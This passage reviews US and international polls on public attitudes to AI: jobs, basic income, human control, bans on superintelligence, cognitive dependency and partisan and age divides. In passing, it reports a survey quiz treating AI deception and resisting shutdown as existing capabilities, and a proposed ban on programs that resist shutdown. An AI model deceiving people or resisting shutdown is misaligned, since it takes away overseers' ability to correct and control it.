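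This is good evidence that the survey answers reflect real attitudes, because people gave them long before they did the task and acted on them even though it left them worse off. But people who use AI six times instead of ten are still using it. The result also concerns an overall score, not the specific statement that no benefit would change one's mind. The score could correlate with AI use even if some people who make that statement would change their minds as soon as they were offered a good enough benefit. People who moralise AI may also have less practice with it, which would make them slower to use it regardless of their moral views.

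The statement itself is probably a poor guide, for several reasons. People can say "never" to an interviewer without giving anything up. The interviewer also asks them to imagine an AI that has proved beneficial, and some won't believe in it. A man who thinks AI lawyers will always invent cases may say that nothing would change his mind because he doesn't expect the proof to arrive. The survey then counts his objection as moral, although it is about performance. Some people may also hold their view less firmly than they say. In experiments published in 2000, Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner found that people who had called a value absolute often relaxed it after trying to think of counterexamples.

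People can also oppose a practice as policy and still take part in it. An illustrator may want AI art banned but use it because her competitors do. Her vote may matter more for regulation than her own use of AI, so the grading task is only a rough test of whether moral opponents would support a law.

*Diverse Perspectives on AI* (Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues, 2025) used a different kind of question to study what would change people's minds. It first asked 197 people whether developers should build particular AI systems. About half judged AI in five jobs, from telemarketer to lawyer, and the rest judged five personal health tools. Participants explained their answer and then completed a sentence about what would reverse it. This wording assumes that something would, so it may make people look more flexible than they are. Similarly, a question that offers the answer "no matter what" may make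 them look more rigid.

The researchers sorted the explanations into cost-benefit reasons, such as saving time, and rules, such as the belief that a human has to do this task. They did this with a language model, which they checked against 100 answers labelled by people. Participants relied on rules more often when they rejected a system. Some rules were about empathy or human contact, which people wanted in certain roles. Participants were less accepting of AI in jobs than of the personal tools, and they disagreed more about it. Because only about 100 people judged the jobs, the study is better evidence of what kinds of reasons people have than of how common those reasons are.

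### What makes replacing a worker unacceptable

*Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) covers 100 ways to use or treat AI, including simply replacing an employee, which was not among the uses named in the moralisation study. The 589 US participants, recruited through Prolific, matched the population in sex, age and political affiliation. Each rated 12 uses from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), so each use received about 70 ratings. Participants also ticked any of five qualities they thought applied to a use: that it is risky, benefits someone, is dishonest, is unnatural, or reduces accountability.

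"Replacing a human worker because an AI performs the job more efficiently" scored 3.68, slightly below the neutral point of 4. The table compares it with other work-related uses of AI. The last five columns give the percentage of participants who ticked each quality.

| Use of AI | Acceptability (1–7) | Risky | Beneficial | Dishonest | Unnatural | Less accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot cares for children | 1.89 | 86 | 15 | 11 | 78 | 47 |
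| AI judges small claims | 2.64 | 68 | 26 | 25 | 50 | 67 |
| AI hires without human review | 2.73 | 64 | 45 | 27 | 51 | 68 |
| AI replaces a worker because it is more efficient | 3.68 | 35 | 63 | 21 | 40 | 44 |
| Robot lectures instead of a teacher | 3.72 | 37 | 53 | 8 | 58 | 48 |
| AI monitors productivity | 4.56 | 16 | 70 | 19 | 30 | 32 |

Almost two-thirds of participants saw a benefit in replacing the worker and only about a third saw a risk, yet the average rating was slightly negative. Friis and Riley's respondents seemed more favorable to better and cheaper AI, perhaps because their question didn't mention a worker being replaced. The two studies also used different scales, so they can only be compared roughly.

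The five qualities together predict acceptance very well. Eriksson and colleagues predicted the average acceptability of each of the 100 uses from a regression fitted to the other 99. The predictions captured 91.4% of the variation, compared with 69.6% using only risk and benefit. People's judgements therefore reflect more than how much they expect AI to benefit or harm them.

In the regression for uses by organisations, a use that nobody ticked any quality for would score 5.92. The score would fall by 2.62 points if everybody called the use unnatural, 2.27 if everybody called it dishonest, 1.64 if everybody called it risky, and 0.99 if everybody said it reduced accountability. It would rise by 1.05 if everybody called the use beneficial, but that estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In personal uses, benefit was the strongest predictor and accountability hardly mattered.

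The percentages for replacing a worker give this prediction:

5.92 − (1.64 × 0.35) + (1.05 × 0.63) − (2.27 × 0.21) − (2.62 × 0.40) − (0.99 × 0.44) ≈ 4.05

The real score was 0.37 lower, possibly because none of the five qualities covers harm to the person who loses the job. With 70 ratings, a gap that size could also be due to chance.

If AI improved until everyone saw replacing the worker as beneficial and nobody thought it risky, the same regression suggests that acceptability would rise by about one point, from 3.68 to roughly 4.6, which is mildly acceptable. Concerns about dishonesty, unnaturalness and lost accountability would still lower it by about two points. A law could address accountability by making a named person answer for the result, but it isn't obvious that a law or a better program would make a use seem more natural. However, this estimate uses attitudes measured at one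 time, and people who saw an AI do a job safely for years might stop finding it unnatural.

The 91.4% probably overstates how well the theory works, because the same people ticked the qualities and rated the acceptability. Someone who dislikes robot childcare may tick "risky" and "unnatural" just to express that dislike. To reduce this problem, Eriksson and colleagues measured each quality separately among people who accepted a use and people who rejected it, then averaged the two. With these neutral measures, the model explained 46.6% of the variation, which is still a lot but about half the original figure. The two groups mostly agreed on which uses were riskier (a correlation of 0.69) but hardly at all on which were beneficial (0.20). People arguing about AI and jobs may therefore disagree about whether there is any benefit, even when they see the same dangers.

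People with more experience of AI also found its uses more acceptable, but the correlation was modest (0.22). Experience may make people more accepting, or people who already accept AI may use it more.

### Earning a living and having a purpose

Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce* (2026) asked voters how people should earn a living and feel that they have a purpose if AI keeps doing more of the work, rather than asking them to judge whether a use of AI is acceptable. The polling firm surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026, and nearly 1,000 answered in their own words.

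The most common theme was work that needs human presence, judgement or feeling, such as nursing, teaching and therapy, and voters aged 18 to 34 raised it most often. Republicans mentioned skilled trades about twice as often as Democrats did. "Learn a trade. AI will never turn a wrench," wrote a Republican woman in her fifties or early sixties. Another Republican woman doubted this could work for everyone and asked, "Are we all supposed to be landscapers?" Democrats suggested a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, about seven times as often as Republicans did.

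Many of these answers predict what AI will be unable to do, which makes them performance-based. One electrician thought his job was safe for 10 to 20 years, but not for good. Others cared about the work itself. A tradesman with 40 years' experience described the reward of coming home tired after a productive day, and a teacher of retirement age feared that AI "removes the need for independent thought." A few wanted to separate income from work altogether, so that people could spend their time on care, art or volunteering.

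Change Research gives no percentages for the themes, and most of the sample didn't write an answer. Those who did may have stronger feelings than the rest. The answers are useful because the voters chose the subjects themselves, and many treated income and purpose as separate problems.

### What would it take to make people quit?

A survey can put a price on this difference by offering people their income without the job. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) reports a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India, which the polling organisation More in Common ran in June and July 2026. Julian Jacobs works at the University of Oxford and at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which also supported the data collection. An AI company's interest in how this subject looks is a reason to want an independent replication, although Jacobs's main conclusion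 does not flatter the industry. He argues that a basic income may be necessary if AI displaces many workers but could fail to make up for what they lose.

Jacobs sorted 6,224 workers by which features of work they rated most important. The largest group, at 33%, was intrinsic workers, who most valued purpose, learning or contributing to society. Transactional workers, who put pay and benefits first, made up 26%. Another 23% most valued belonging and company at work, and 17% most valued status. In the United States, transactional workers were the largest group, at 38%. The groups were spread quite evenly across income levels, with intrinsic workers making up 32% of those in the lowest third of households by income and 34% of those in the highest.

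However, the sorting leans towards non-monetary motives. About a third of the classified workers gave their highest score to two or three kinds of reward, and Jacobs assigned each of them to the kind that the fewest workers scored that highly. Someone who called pay, benefits, purpose, learning and contribution all "very important" therefore counts as intrinsic. About three-quarters of workers were classified as not transactional, but that doesn't mean they all value another reward more than pay.

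Jacobs then offered workers a guaranteed income, with their benefits preserved, if they would quit their current job. The first offer was 60% of their salary, and it rose in steps of 10 percentage points to 120%. His model of the decision is simple:

T* = M + (N<sub>W</sub> − N<sub>NW</sub>) ÷ α

T* is the smallest guaranteed income a worker would accept to stop working, and M is their current pay. N<sub>W</sub> is the non-monetary value of working, N<sub>NW</sub> is that of not working, and α is how much the worker values an extra unit of money. If a woman earns $60,000 a year and would lose purpose and friendships she values at $6,000 a year by leaving, she needs a guaranteed income of $66,000 a year to quit.

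A slight majority of workers would leave their jobs in exchange for 80% of their salary, and about three-quarters would for 100%. In the model, N<sub>NW</sub> is larger than N<sub>W</sub> for those who would accept less than their full salary. They would give up part of their pay to stop working, whatever meaning they find in their jobs. This complicates the argument for protecting jobs because work gives life meaning.

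But 20% of workers refused even 120%. The share was almost 29% in India, where the online sample was mostly urban graduates, and between 16% and 18% in the other three countries. Some may have refused because they expected a promotion or didn't believe that such a guarantee would last. Jacobs found little evidence that expected promotions explained the refusals. Workers under 30, who have the most pay rises ahead of them, asked for the least on average, and refusal was about equally common among low and high earners. He didn't report testing whether people trusted the guarantee.

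### Pricing the love of a job

Among workers who accepted some offer, intrinsic workers demanded 1.85 percentage points more of their salary than transactional workers did, after Jacobs adjusted for income, occupation, age, country and other differences. That is $1,110 a year on a salary of $60,000, roughly the median for full-time workers in the United States.

That figure is too low because it omits the workers who refused every offer, who are the most attached to their jobs. Leaving them out removes 23% of intrinsic workers but only 14% of transactional workers. Among workers who accepted an offer, Jacobs's unadjusted averages are 78% of salary for intrinsic workers and 77% for transactional workers. Counting the refusers as accepting 120% raises the averages to about 88% and 83%, widening the gap from one point to nearly five. This estimate is still conservative because the refusers had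 turned down 120%.

The premium depends on what one assumes the refusers would have accepted:

| Treatment of workers who refused every offer | Intrinsic premium, percentage points of salary | Dollars a year on a $60,000 salary |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 1.85 | $1,110 |
| Would accept 120% | 4.58 | $2,748 |
| Would accept 130% | 5.30 | $3,180 |
| Somewhere above 120%, estimated statistically | 5.77 | $3,462 |
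| Would accept 200% | 10.36 | $6,216 |

The statistical estimate comes from a Tobit model, which assumes that people's minimum prices follow a bell curve and uses the observed part of the curve to estimate the part above 120%. All five figures measure how much more an intrinsic worker wants than a transactional one, not the total value of the job to either. They are also averages, so a few thousand dollars is a poor measure of what a teacher who would refuse any sum would lose if a program took over her class.

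Status-driven workers asked for less than transactional ones, which is unexpected if people ask for more when they value work for reasons besides money. Jacobs suggests that status-driven workers see a guaranteed income as money to live on while they look for something more prestigious. When he asked how people would use their time if they lost their job and had a basic income, 55% of status-driven workers mentioned paid work or starting a business. Among intrinsic workers, 57% chose volunteering or caring for others, while 79% of transactional workers chose leisure or travel. People could choose several activities, however, and 46% of transactional workers also chose volunteering or care, so many people who work mainly for money still want to be useful when they don't need it.

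In every group, workers who thought AI was likely to replace them would quit for a smaller guaranteed income. Perhaps such an income looks better to someone whose job may disappear anyway, or perhaps pessimistic people tend both to expect to lose their jobs and to accept less. Jacobs says his data can't distinguish between these explanations. If the first is right, people may accept less to quit as AI improves, even though they value their work as much as before.

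### Attachment to work and political attitudes

Earlier research has linked automation to support for populist parties, and welfare payments don't seem to have prevented it. Jacobs suspected this was because payments don't replace the purpose, company and standing that people get from work. He expected workers who value their jobs for these things to react more strongly to the threat of AI.

His first results showed the opposite. The more likely people thought AI was to replace them in the next ten years, the less negative they were about its effect on their country's politics. The link was weakest among transactional workers and strongest among status-driven ones. This is partly because many people who expect AI to take their job aren't gloomy about it. Among workers who expected to be replaced, 44% of the intrinsic group and 54% of the status-driven group thought AI would be good for the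 number of jobs in their industry, compared with 23% of transactional workers. People who are enthusiastic about AI may expect it to replace them because they think it is so capable.

Jacobs then found that people who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry were much more pessimistic about its political effect. On this measure, the increase in pessimism was steeper among workers with non-monetary motives, as he had predicted. The evidence would be stronger if both measures had agreed. The questions about industry and politics also both asked whether AI's effect would be good or bad, so people who tend to answer "bad" would produce some of the correlation. Jacobs acknowledges this but argues that it can't explain the differences between groups.

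In Britain, where the survey included extra political questions, people who expected AI to hurt jobs in their industry were also more likely to believe that the political and economic system is rigged. Among intrinsic and transactional workers, those who expected this harm were more supportive of redistribution. These are correlations from a single survey, and causation could run in either direction. A worker who already thinks the system is rigged may therefore expect AI to be used against people like him. The results also don't show whether workers who love their jobs want a law reserving those jobs for humans, because none of the political questions Jacobs analysed was about such a law.

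He found no significant link between expecting to lose one's job to AI and intending to vote for a right-wing or populist party in any of the four groups, and the groups didn't differ in how many such voters they contained. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest effect, and they combine parties from four very different countries. They also cover workers who expect to lose their jobs to AI, most of whom presumably still have them.

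## Opinion on AI that outthinks people and on keeping it under human control

People who would gladly let AI do their filing, or even their whole job, may still not want superintelligence, meaning AI that outthinks everyone. Some pollsters ask whether anyone should build it, and others ask whether people should stay in control of AI. These are separate questions, because a person may welcome an AI cleverer than any scientist as long as people control it.

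### Eight in ten want AI under human control

AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from AmeriSpeak, NORC's probability-based panel, online and by telephone. The interviews took place between September 24 and 28, 2026, about five weeks before the midterm elections. AP-NORC asked how important various goals should be in the US government's approach to AI. Ortutay and Sanders report that about eight in ten adults called it "extremely" or "very" important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Most also gave these ratings to limiting environmental harm and growing the economy. About half gave them to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

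It's easy to call a goal important, and the poll didn't ask what people would give up for human control. But respondents didn't rate every goal highly. They rated human control about 30 points higher than competition with China, although President Trump's main argument against slowing AI down is that China would gain an advantage.

Democrats and Republicans gave human control similar ratings but disagreed about how fast AI is developing. According to Labow, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said it was developing too fast. If about eight in ten Republicans want human control to be a priority, then at least a quarter of Republicans want it without finding the pace too fast. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in Albuquerque, may be one of them. She told the Associated Press that AI can make people lazy but that "the speed doesn't really bother me".

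The party gap may be recent. In a poll for the Economist at the turn of June, YouGov (2026) found 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans answering "too quickly", a gap of five points rather than 22. Trump's opposition to a slowdown may have changed some Republicans' minds over the summer, though two polls from different panels aren't enough to establish that.

Most people want the government to keep AI under control, but few trust the politicians who would have to do it. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democratic Party more on AI, 21% trusted the Republican Party more, and 39% trusted neither. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better on AI. Thirty-one percent approved of Trump's handling of the issue. A Quinnipiac University poll published the same autumn found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. "Human control" is popular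 partly because respondents can decide for themselves which people would be in control.

### Should anyone build superintelligence?

Americans had doubts about AI that outthinks people years before ChatGPT came out. A 2018 survey by Zhang and Allan Dafoe found mixed support for developing "high-level machine intelligence" (Zhang, 2019). Respondents expected it to do more harm than good, and on average they put the chance that it would arrive within ten years at 54%.

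In 2023, the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey by the Sentience Institute, a research nonprofit, found that 63% of US adults supported a ban on artificial general intelligence smarter than humans. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 64% also supported a global ban on data centers large enough to train such systems.

Some of that support may come from people who agree with whatever a pollster proposes. AIMS allows a rough check because it asked about another policy with two opposite wordings. 71% of people said yes when asked if they supported regulation that slows AI development, and 37% said yes when asked if they opposed it. These figures add up to 108%, so at least 8% of people must have agreed with whichever version they got. Subtracting 8 points from the 63% who supported a ban would leave 55%, still a majority.

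The most detailed survey on the subject came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. In October 2025 it released the survey of 2,000 US adults alongside a public statement it had organised calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* quotes its director, Anthony Aguirre: "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK." The institute had an interest in finding high support for its position, so the wording of the survey questions matters more than usual.

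Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the polling firm's own account, includes the text that respondents read. The text described "superhuman AI" as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", with examples including inventing new technologies and outmaneuvering human organisations. It said that Meta and OpenAI had stated they intended to build it, and that many researchers thought AI could go from expert level to superhuman within months or even weeks. It then mentioned "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks". The wording is fairly balanced, although the sentence about weeks could alarm someone who had never heard the idea.

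Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) leads with the finding that 64% think superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never exist. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* breaks that figure down: 30% said never, and 34% said only after it is confirmed to be safe and controllable. (The article discloses that the institute is a donor to Transformer's publisher.) The two groups agree about what to do now, but they would disagree if the technology were proven safe. A further 16% took an intermediate position, and 16% would let companies go ahead in the normal way or as fast as possible.

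The institute also stresses that better-informed people want tighter rules. Bryson Gillette tested respondents' knowledge of what AI can already do, and 72% of high scorers either rejected superhuman AI or wanted it to wait for proof of safety, compared with 49% of low scorers. But the quiz's correct answers included that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous would get these items right without knowing much about it, so the quiz partly measures the worry it is supposed to explain.

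Two polls from September 2026 give similar totals. Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about superintelligence, which it described as AI that outdoes people at almost everything, from science to strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The 58% probably also includes both people who would never allow superintelligence and people who want proof of safety first.

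Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules, and permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams reports that 68% of voters supported the bill and 25% opposed it, with 63% of Republicans in favor. According to the article, the bill would ban programs that can surpass human cognition and resist attempts to shut them down. A voter could support that ban out of fear of programs that can't be shut down, even if she doesn't object to AI that outthinks people.

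### Ban, pause or slow down

Support for stopping AI depends heavily on the alternatives people are given. The clearest evidence comes from AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), which surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels in June 2026. Voters chose between two policies at a time. The options were a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe; mandatory safety and security standards; and no regulation, with users alone responsible for illegal activity. The ban beat no regulation by 63% to 17%, but its support fell by about two-thirds, to 21%, when the alternative was mandatory standards, which 66% chose.

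The table sets these results beside the other polls.

| Poll | Policy | Alternative offered | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, 2023 | Ban on smarter-than-human AI | None | 63% |
| *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, 2023 | Six-month pause | None | 69% |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Immediate pause until proven safe | None | 64% |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Slow, heavily regulated development | None | 73% |
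| Bryson Gillette, 2025 | Never build superhuman AI | Build it once confirmed safe, among others | 30% |
| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | Temporary ban on more powerful AI | No regulation | 63% |
| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | Temporary ban on more powerful AI | Mandatory standards | 21% |
| Common Dreams, 2026 | Pause, plus permanent ban on superintelligence | None | 68% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026 | Stop until safety can be evaluated | Slow down, among others | 30% |

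Many people accept a ban or a pause only if the alternative is to carry on as before. Between 63% and 69% accept one when the poll offers nothing milder, but only 21% to 30% choose one when there is a milder option. The polls differ in sponsor, year, sample and what would be stopped, so the narrowness of each range is partly luck. The gap between the two ranges is far too large to be luck, and it fits CBS News's finding that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it.

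Most people would accept slower AI development as a result of safety rules, but few seem to want a slowdown for its own sake. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% would not. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, asked Americans to pick up to three measures that would best ensure AI is developed in humanity's interest. Legal liability for harm came first with 47%, followed by putting safety before growth with 44%, while 27% picked slowing AI development for safety. The last figure is low partly because that option competed with putting safety before growth, which many people would take to mean going more slowly.

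The most popular proposals don't include a specific delay. The AI Policy Institute reports that 86% of voters agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and only 6% disagreed. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. Agree-or-disagree questions inflate support, as the AIMS check showed, but not by enough to overturn majorities this large. However, the proposals are easy to accept because they leave important details open. The institute notes that its question didn't specify how the off switch would work, and researchers still consider reliable shutdown an unsolved problem. Requiring companies to demonstrate control first could mean a few months of testing or, if nobody ever solves that problem, a permanent ban.

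### The fear that people will stop thinking

An AI that obeys every instruction could still leave people worse at thinking, because they would no longer need to do it. Anthropic's survey found that 56% of Americans worry about this "cognitive dependency", which the company describes as AI leaving people unable to think for themselves. Only job loss worried more people, at 64%.

YouGov surveyed 51,993 people aged 16 and over from its online panel for Anthropic between November 1 and December 11, 2025. As an AI company, Anthropic has an interest in how the public's fears are portrayed, though some of the results are unfavorable to the industry. For example, only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used.

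Respondents saw a list of 20 possible harms, flagged those that concerned them personally, and rated each on a five-point scale. Anthropic set a low bar for worry, counting every answer above the lowest point, so the 56% who worried about dependency include people who are only somewhat worried. But respondents first had to pick the harm out of a long list, which tends to lower the figures. This may be why only 27% worried about a rogue AI destroying civilisation, the lowest figure of the 20 according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*. Ten months later, Quinnipiac asked directly whether future AI could threaten human survival, and 73% were very or somewhat concerned. The news had changed by then, and Quinnipiac's question also covers people who use AI to kill, but much of the 46-point gap must come from the difference in method. Dependency could well have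 scored above 56% if Anthropic had asked about it alone.

Worry about dependency was most common among people in arts and design and in education (61% in both) and least common among construction workers (39%). In a separate study of 81,000 Claude users, educators were 2.5 to 3 times as likely as the average user to say they had seen people's thinking skills decline, presumably in students, so their worry may come from experience. Americans who use AI daily at work were less likely to worry about dependency (46%) than those who never use it at work (62%).

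Anthropic describes the fear of depending on AI as mostly anticipatory. It asked people how much disruption they would feel if AI became unavailable tomorrow. About a fifth of those who worry about dependency expected significant disruption, compared with about a third of those who don't. These figures mean that about a quarter of Americans expect significant disruption, and that more than half of that quarter aren't worried about depending on AI.

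That result is less reassuring than the word "anticipatory" suggests. People who fear dependency may avoid AI for that reason, and so would not miss it. The people who would miss it most are also the least worried, as one would expect if people become dependent without noticing. People can also miss a tool without having lost a skill. Losing her spreadsheet would badly disrupt an accountant's work, but she would still know how to add. Finding out whether people are losing the ability to think requires testing their thinking, which no opinion survey does.

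Many people also want to keep AI out of their own work. Anthropic asked about 14 workplace tasks, and for most of them a majority wanted no AI involvement in their own job, which rules out help as well as automation. People were more willing to involve AI in tasks they thought it did well, which is consistent with objections about performance. But 75% thought AI was at least as good as humans at research, and nearly half still wanted no AI involvement in tasks like research and data analysis. At least a fifth of Americans must therefore rate AI as equal or better at research and still not want it involved in such tasks in their own job. Some of them may have jobs with no research in them. Others may enjoy that part of the job, or fear that if AI does it well, it will soon do the rest of their job too.

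### Fear of harm, or a wish to remain the most capable?

People could oppose superintelligence because they expect it to cause harm or because they want humans to remain the most capable minds. This is the same distinction as the one between performance-based and principle-based objections to AI in a job. Voters who expect harm should settle for a test that proves superintelligence safe, but those who want humans to remain the most capable would want a permanent ban even with that proof.

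Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey comes closest to separating fear of harm from objection in principle. The 34% who would allow superhuman AI once someone confirms it is safe evidently fear harm. They and the 32% who were even less cautious make up about two-thirds of adults, and seem to have no objection in principle. Some of the 30% who said "never" may think humans should stay on top, but others may not believe that anyone could control such a system, as most voters didn't in the firm's 2026 survey. So 30% probably overestimates principled opposition.

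The survey also asked the same people about "expert-level AI", which would match skilled humans rather than surpass them. Here 17% said never, 13 points fewer than for superhuman AI. This gap is consistent with people objecting to being surpassed, but the descriptions differed in other ways too. Respondents read about "significant risks" from expert-level AI and "extreme risks" from superhuman AI, so someone who cared only about danger would also have been more opposed to superhuman AI.

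The reasons people gave don't settle whether they object to AI outthinking them. About two-thirds of respondents said the replacement of human decision-making was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI (65%), but nearly the same share said so of human extinction (66%), loss of control (66%) and the concentration of power (65%). Respondents rated each reason separately, and most opponents of superhuman AI probably agreed with every argument on their side. The reasons in favor are more informative. Solving all major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop superhuman AI for 67%, and a bad one for only 14%. People who wanted humans to remain the best scientists would be unlikely to call that a good reason. Curing diseases was likewise the top hope for AI among Anthropic's respondents, with 48% placing it in their top three, while therapy and relief from loneliness were at the bottom.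 They seem happy for AI to outdo people at science, but much less keen on it as a companion.

Some of the unease also appears to be more principled. A University of Wisconsin–Madison survey found that 64.4% of Americans at least somewhat agreed that AI in science and technology will "make it too difficult to say what is human and what is not". Yet 65.9% agreed that it will "allow humanity to push beyond its current limits", so at least three in ten agreed with both. In the AIMS survey, more respondents supported global bans on AI-enhanced humans (71%) and robot-human hybrids (72%) than a ban on smarter-than-human AI (63%). Fear of losing control to machines can't easily explain that difference, because an enhanced human is still a human. Many people may care more about keeping humans recognisably human than about keeping them the cleverest.

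Even people whose only concern about AI is harm might not be satisfied by what engineers call safe AI. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents. An AI that reliably follows orders would remove the danger from rogue agents, but it would not stop people from ordering it to cause harm and could make those people more dangerous. When a pollster asks whether superintelligence should be developed once it is "safe", respondents who distrust the companies, the president and both parties may reasonably wonder who will use it.

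Better questions could separate these motives. A pollster could ask people whether they would still forbid superintelligence if it had been proved harmless and obedient. Friis and Riley did this with jobs by describing AI that was better and cheaper. Oldemburgo de Mello's team asked opponents of uses such as AI art whether any benefit would change their minds, and pollsters could ask the same of the 30% who say "never" to superintelligence. A conjoint experiment would be even better, because it could vary whether an AI matches or surpasses the best human experts, how strong the proof of safety is, and who controls the system. If people rejected the more capable AI more often when the proof and the controller were the same, they would be objecting to its superiority. None of the superintelligence polls described here did any of this.

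The fear of cognitive dependency needs its own survey question, because people would be tempted to rely more on a safe and reliable AI. Anthropic asked what people would feel if AI disappeared tomorrow. It would learn more about what they value by asking whether it would still bother them that people had stopped thinking for themselves if AI were certain never to disappear. Those who say no were afraid of being left helpless, while those who say yes think people ought to use their minds even when they don't need to.

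## How views differ by age, party, sex, occupation and country

A national poll averages the answers of people with different stakes in AI, such as a student about to look for work and a director who hopes to save on salaries. Lawmakers answer to particular voters, so it matters who is worried as well as how many people are.

Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked all its respondents the same questions, so its figures show how large some of the divides are. The table gives results from summer 2026, plus answers to a spring question about people's own jobs. The last column excludes people who don't work.

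| Group | AI will be bad for the US | AI will be bad for jobs | Government has done too little to regulate AI | Worried about own job or hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 41% | 66% | 80% | 48% |
| Republicans | 36% | 50% | 58% | 31% |
| Aged 18–29 | 47% | 69% | 74% | 33% |
| Aged 30–49 | 42% | 57% | 64% | 48% |
| Aged 50–64 | 40% | 60% | 67% | 40% |
| Aged 65 and over | 30% | 50% | 70% | 31% |
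| Didn't use AI in the past month | 54% | 58% | 71% | 46% |
| Used AI many times or almost daily | 29% | 57% | 63% | 42% |

Some of these groups are small, so chance alone could produce a gap of about 8 points between the parties, or about 11 between the youngest and oldest adults.

Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both surveys, which gives a rough test of whether individuals hold steady opinions about AI. Their answers about its effect on the country had a correlation of 0.64 across the four months. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to others, and 0 would mean that the first answers did not help predict the second. The correlation for how often people used AI, which is a question of fact rather than opinion, was only slightly higher at 0.66. This consistency suggests that people were not making up their opinions on the spot.

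### Young adults have caught up

For years, young Americans were the least worried about AI. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), based on a June survey of 3,488 adults, shows how that changed. The table gives the share of each age group who are more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life.

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
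|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Concern about AI among people over 30 jumped between 2022 and 2023, when chatbots became widely known, but has risen little since. Among those aged 50 to 64, it has fallen by 12 points. Young adults' concern has risen by 16 points since 2024, and the gap between the youngest and oldest groups has shrunk from 20 points to 4. Over five years, the share of under-30s who are mainly excited fell from 25% to 11%. The Bentley-Gallup survey found a similar shift among young adults.

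Some of this change comes from new people entering the group, since those aged 18 to 22 in 2026 were still children in 2021. But many young people must also have changed their minds. If the share who were mainly concerned had stayed at 31% among those who were already adults in 2021, about 89% of the newcomers would have to be mainly concerned to bring the whole group to 55%.

Young people are now about as worried as older people on Pew's question, but they are more negative on Annenberg's, where 47% of them expect AI to be bad for the country, compared with 30% of over-65s. The two questions measure different things. A 70-year-old may dislike talking to a chatbot when she calls her bank and still doubt that AI will do the country much harm.

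Concern about jobs is part of the reason for the change. Pew found that the share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, and the Quinnipiac University Poll found Generation Z the most pessimistic about jobs. Yet young workers are less worried about their own jobs than workers aged 30 to 49. In Annenberg's surveys, young and old differ most on the environment, which 67% of under-30s and 35% of over-65s expect AI to harm. For the creative arts, the figures are 53% and 32%. A law that protected jobs would therefore address only some of young adults' concerns about AI.

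Young people in other countries seem to have kept more of their enthusiasm for AI. Ipsos' *Understanding Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) reports that, across 32 countries, people under 35 are the most likely to be nervous about AI (52%) and the most likely to be excited (56%). In Britain, King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) found that 46% of people aged 16 to 29 were excited about new job opportunities from AI, compared with 28% of the public. In both groups, 69% worried about the economic impact of job losses.

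### Is AI becoming a partisan issue?

In September 2026, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans said the risks of AI were very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The parties had differed little in June 2025, when 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI, according to figures from Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, reprinted by the blog prorevnews (2026). Republicans had been the more concerned party since 2021, but their concern fell by nine points after 2023 while Democrats' concern grew.

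Liberals have become more concerned about AI ending humanity, while conservatives' level of concern has barely changed. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023. By September 2026, the figure was 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives.

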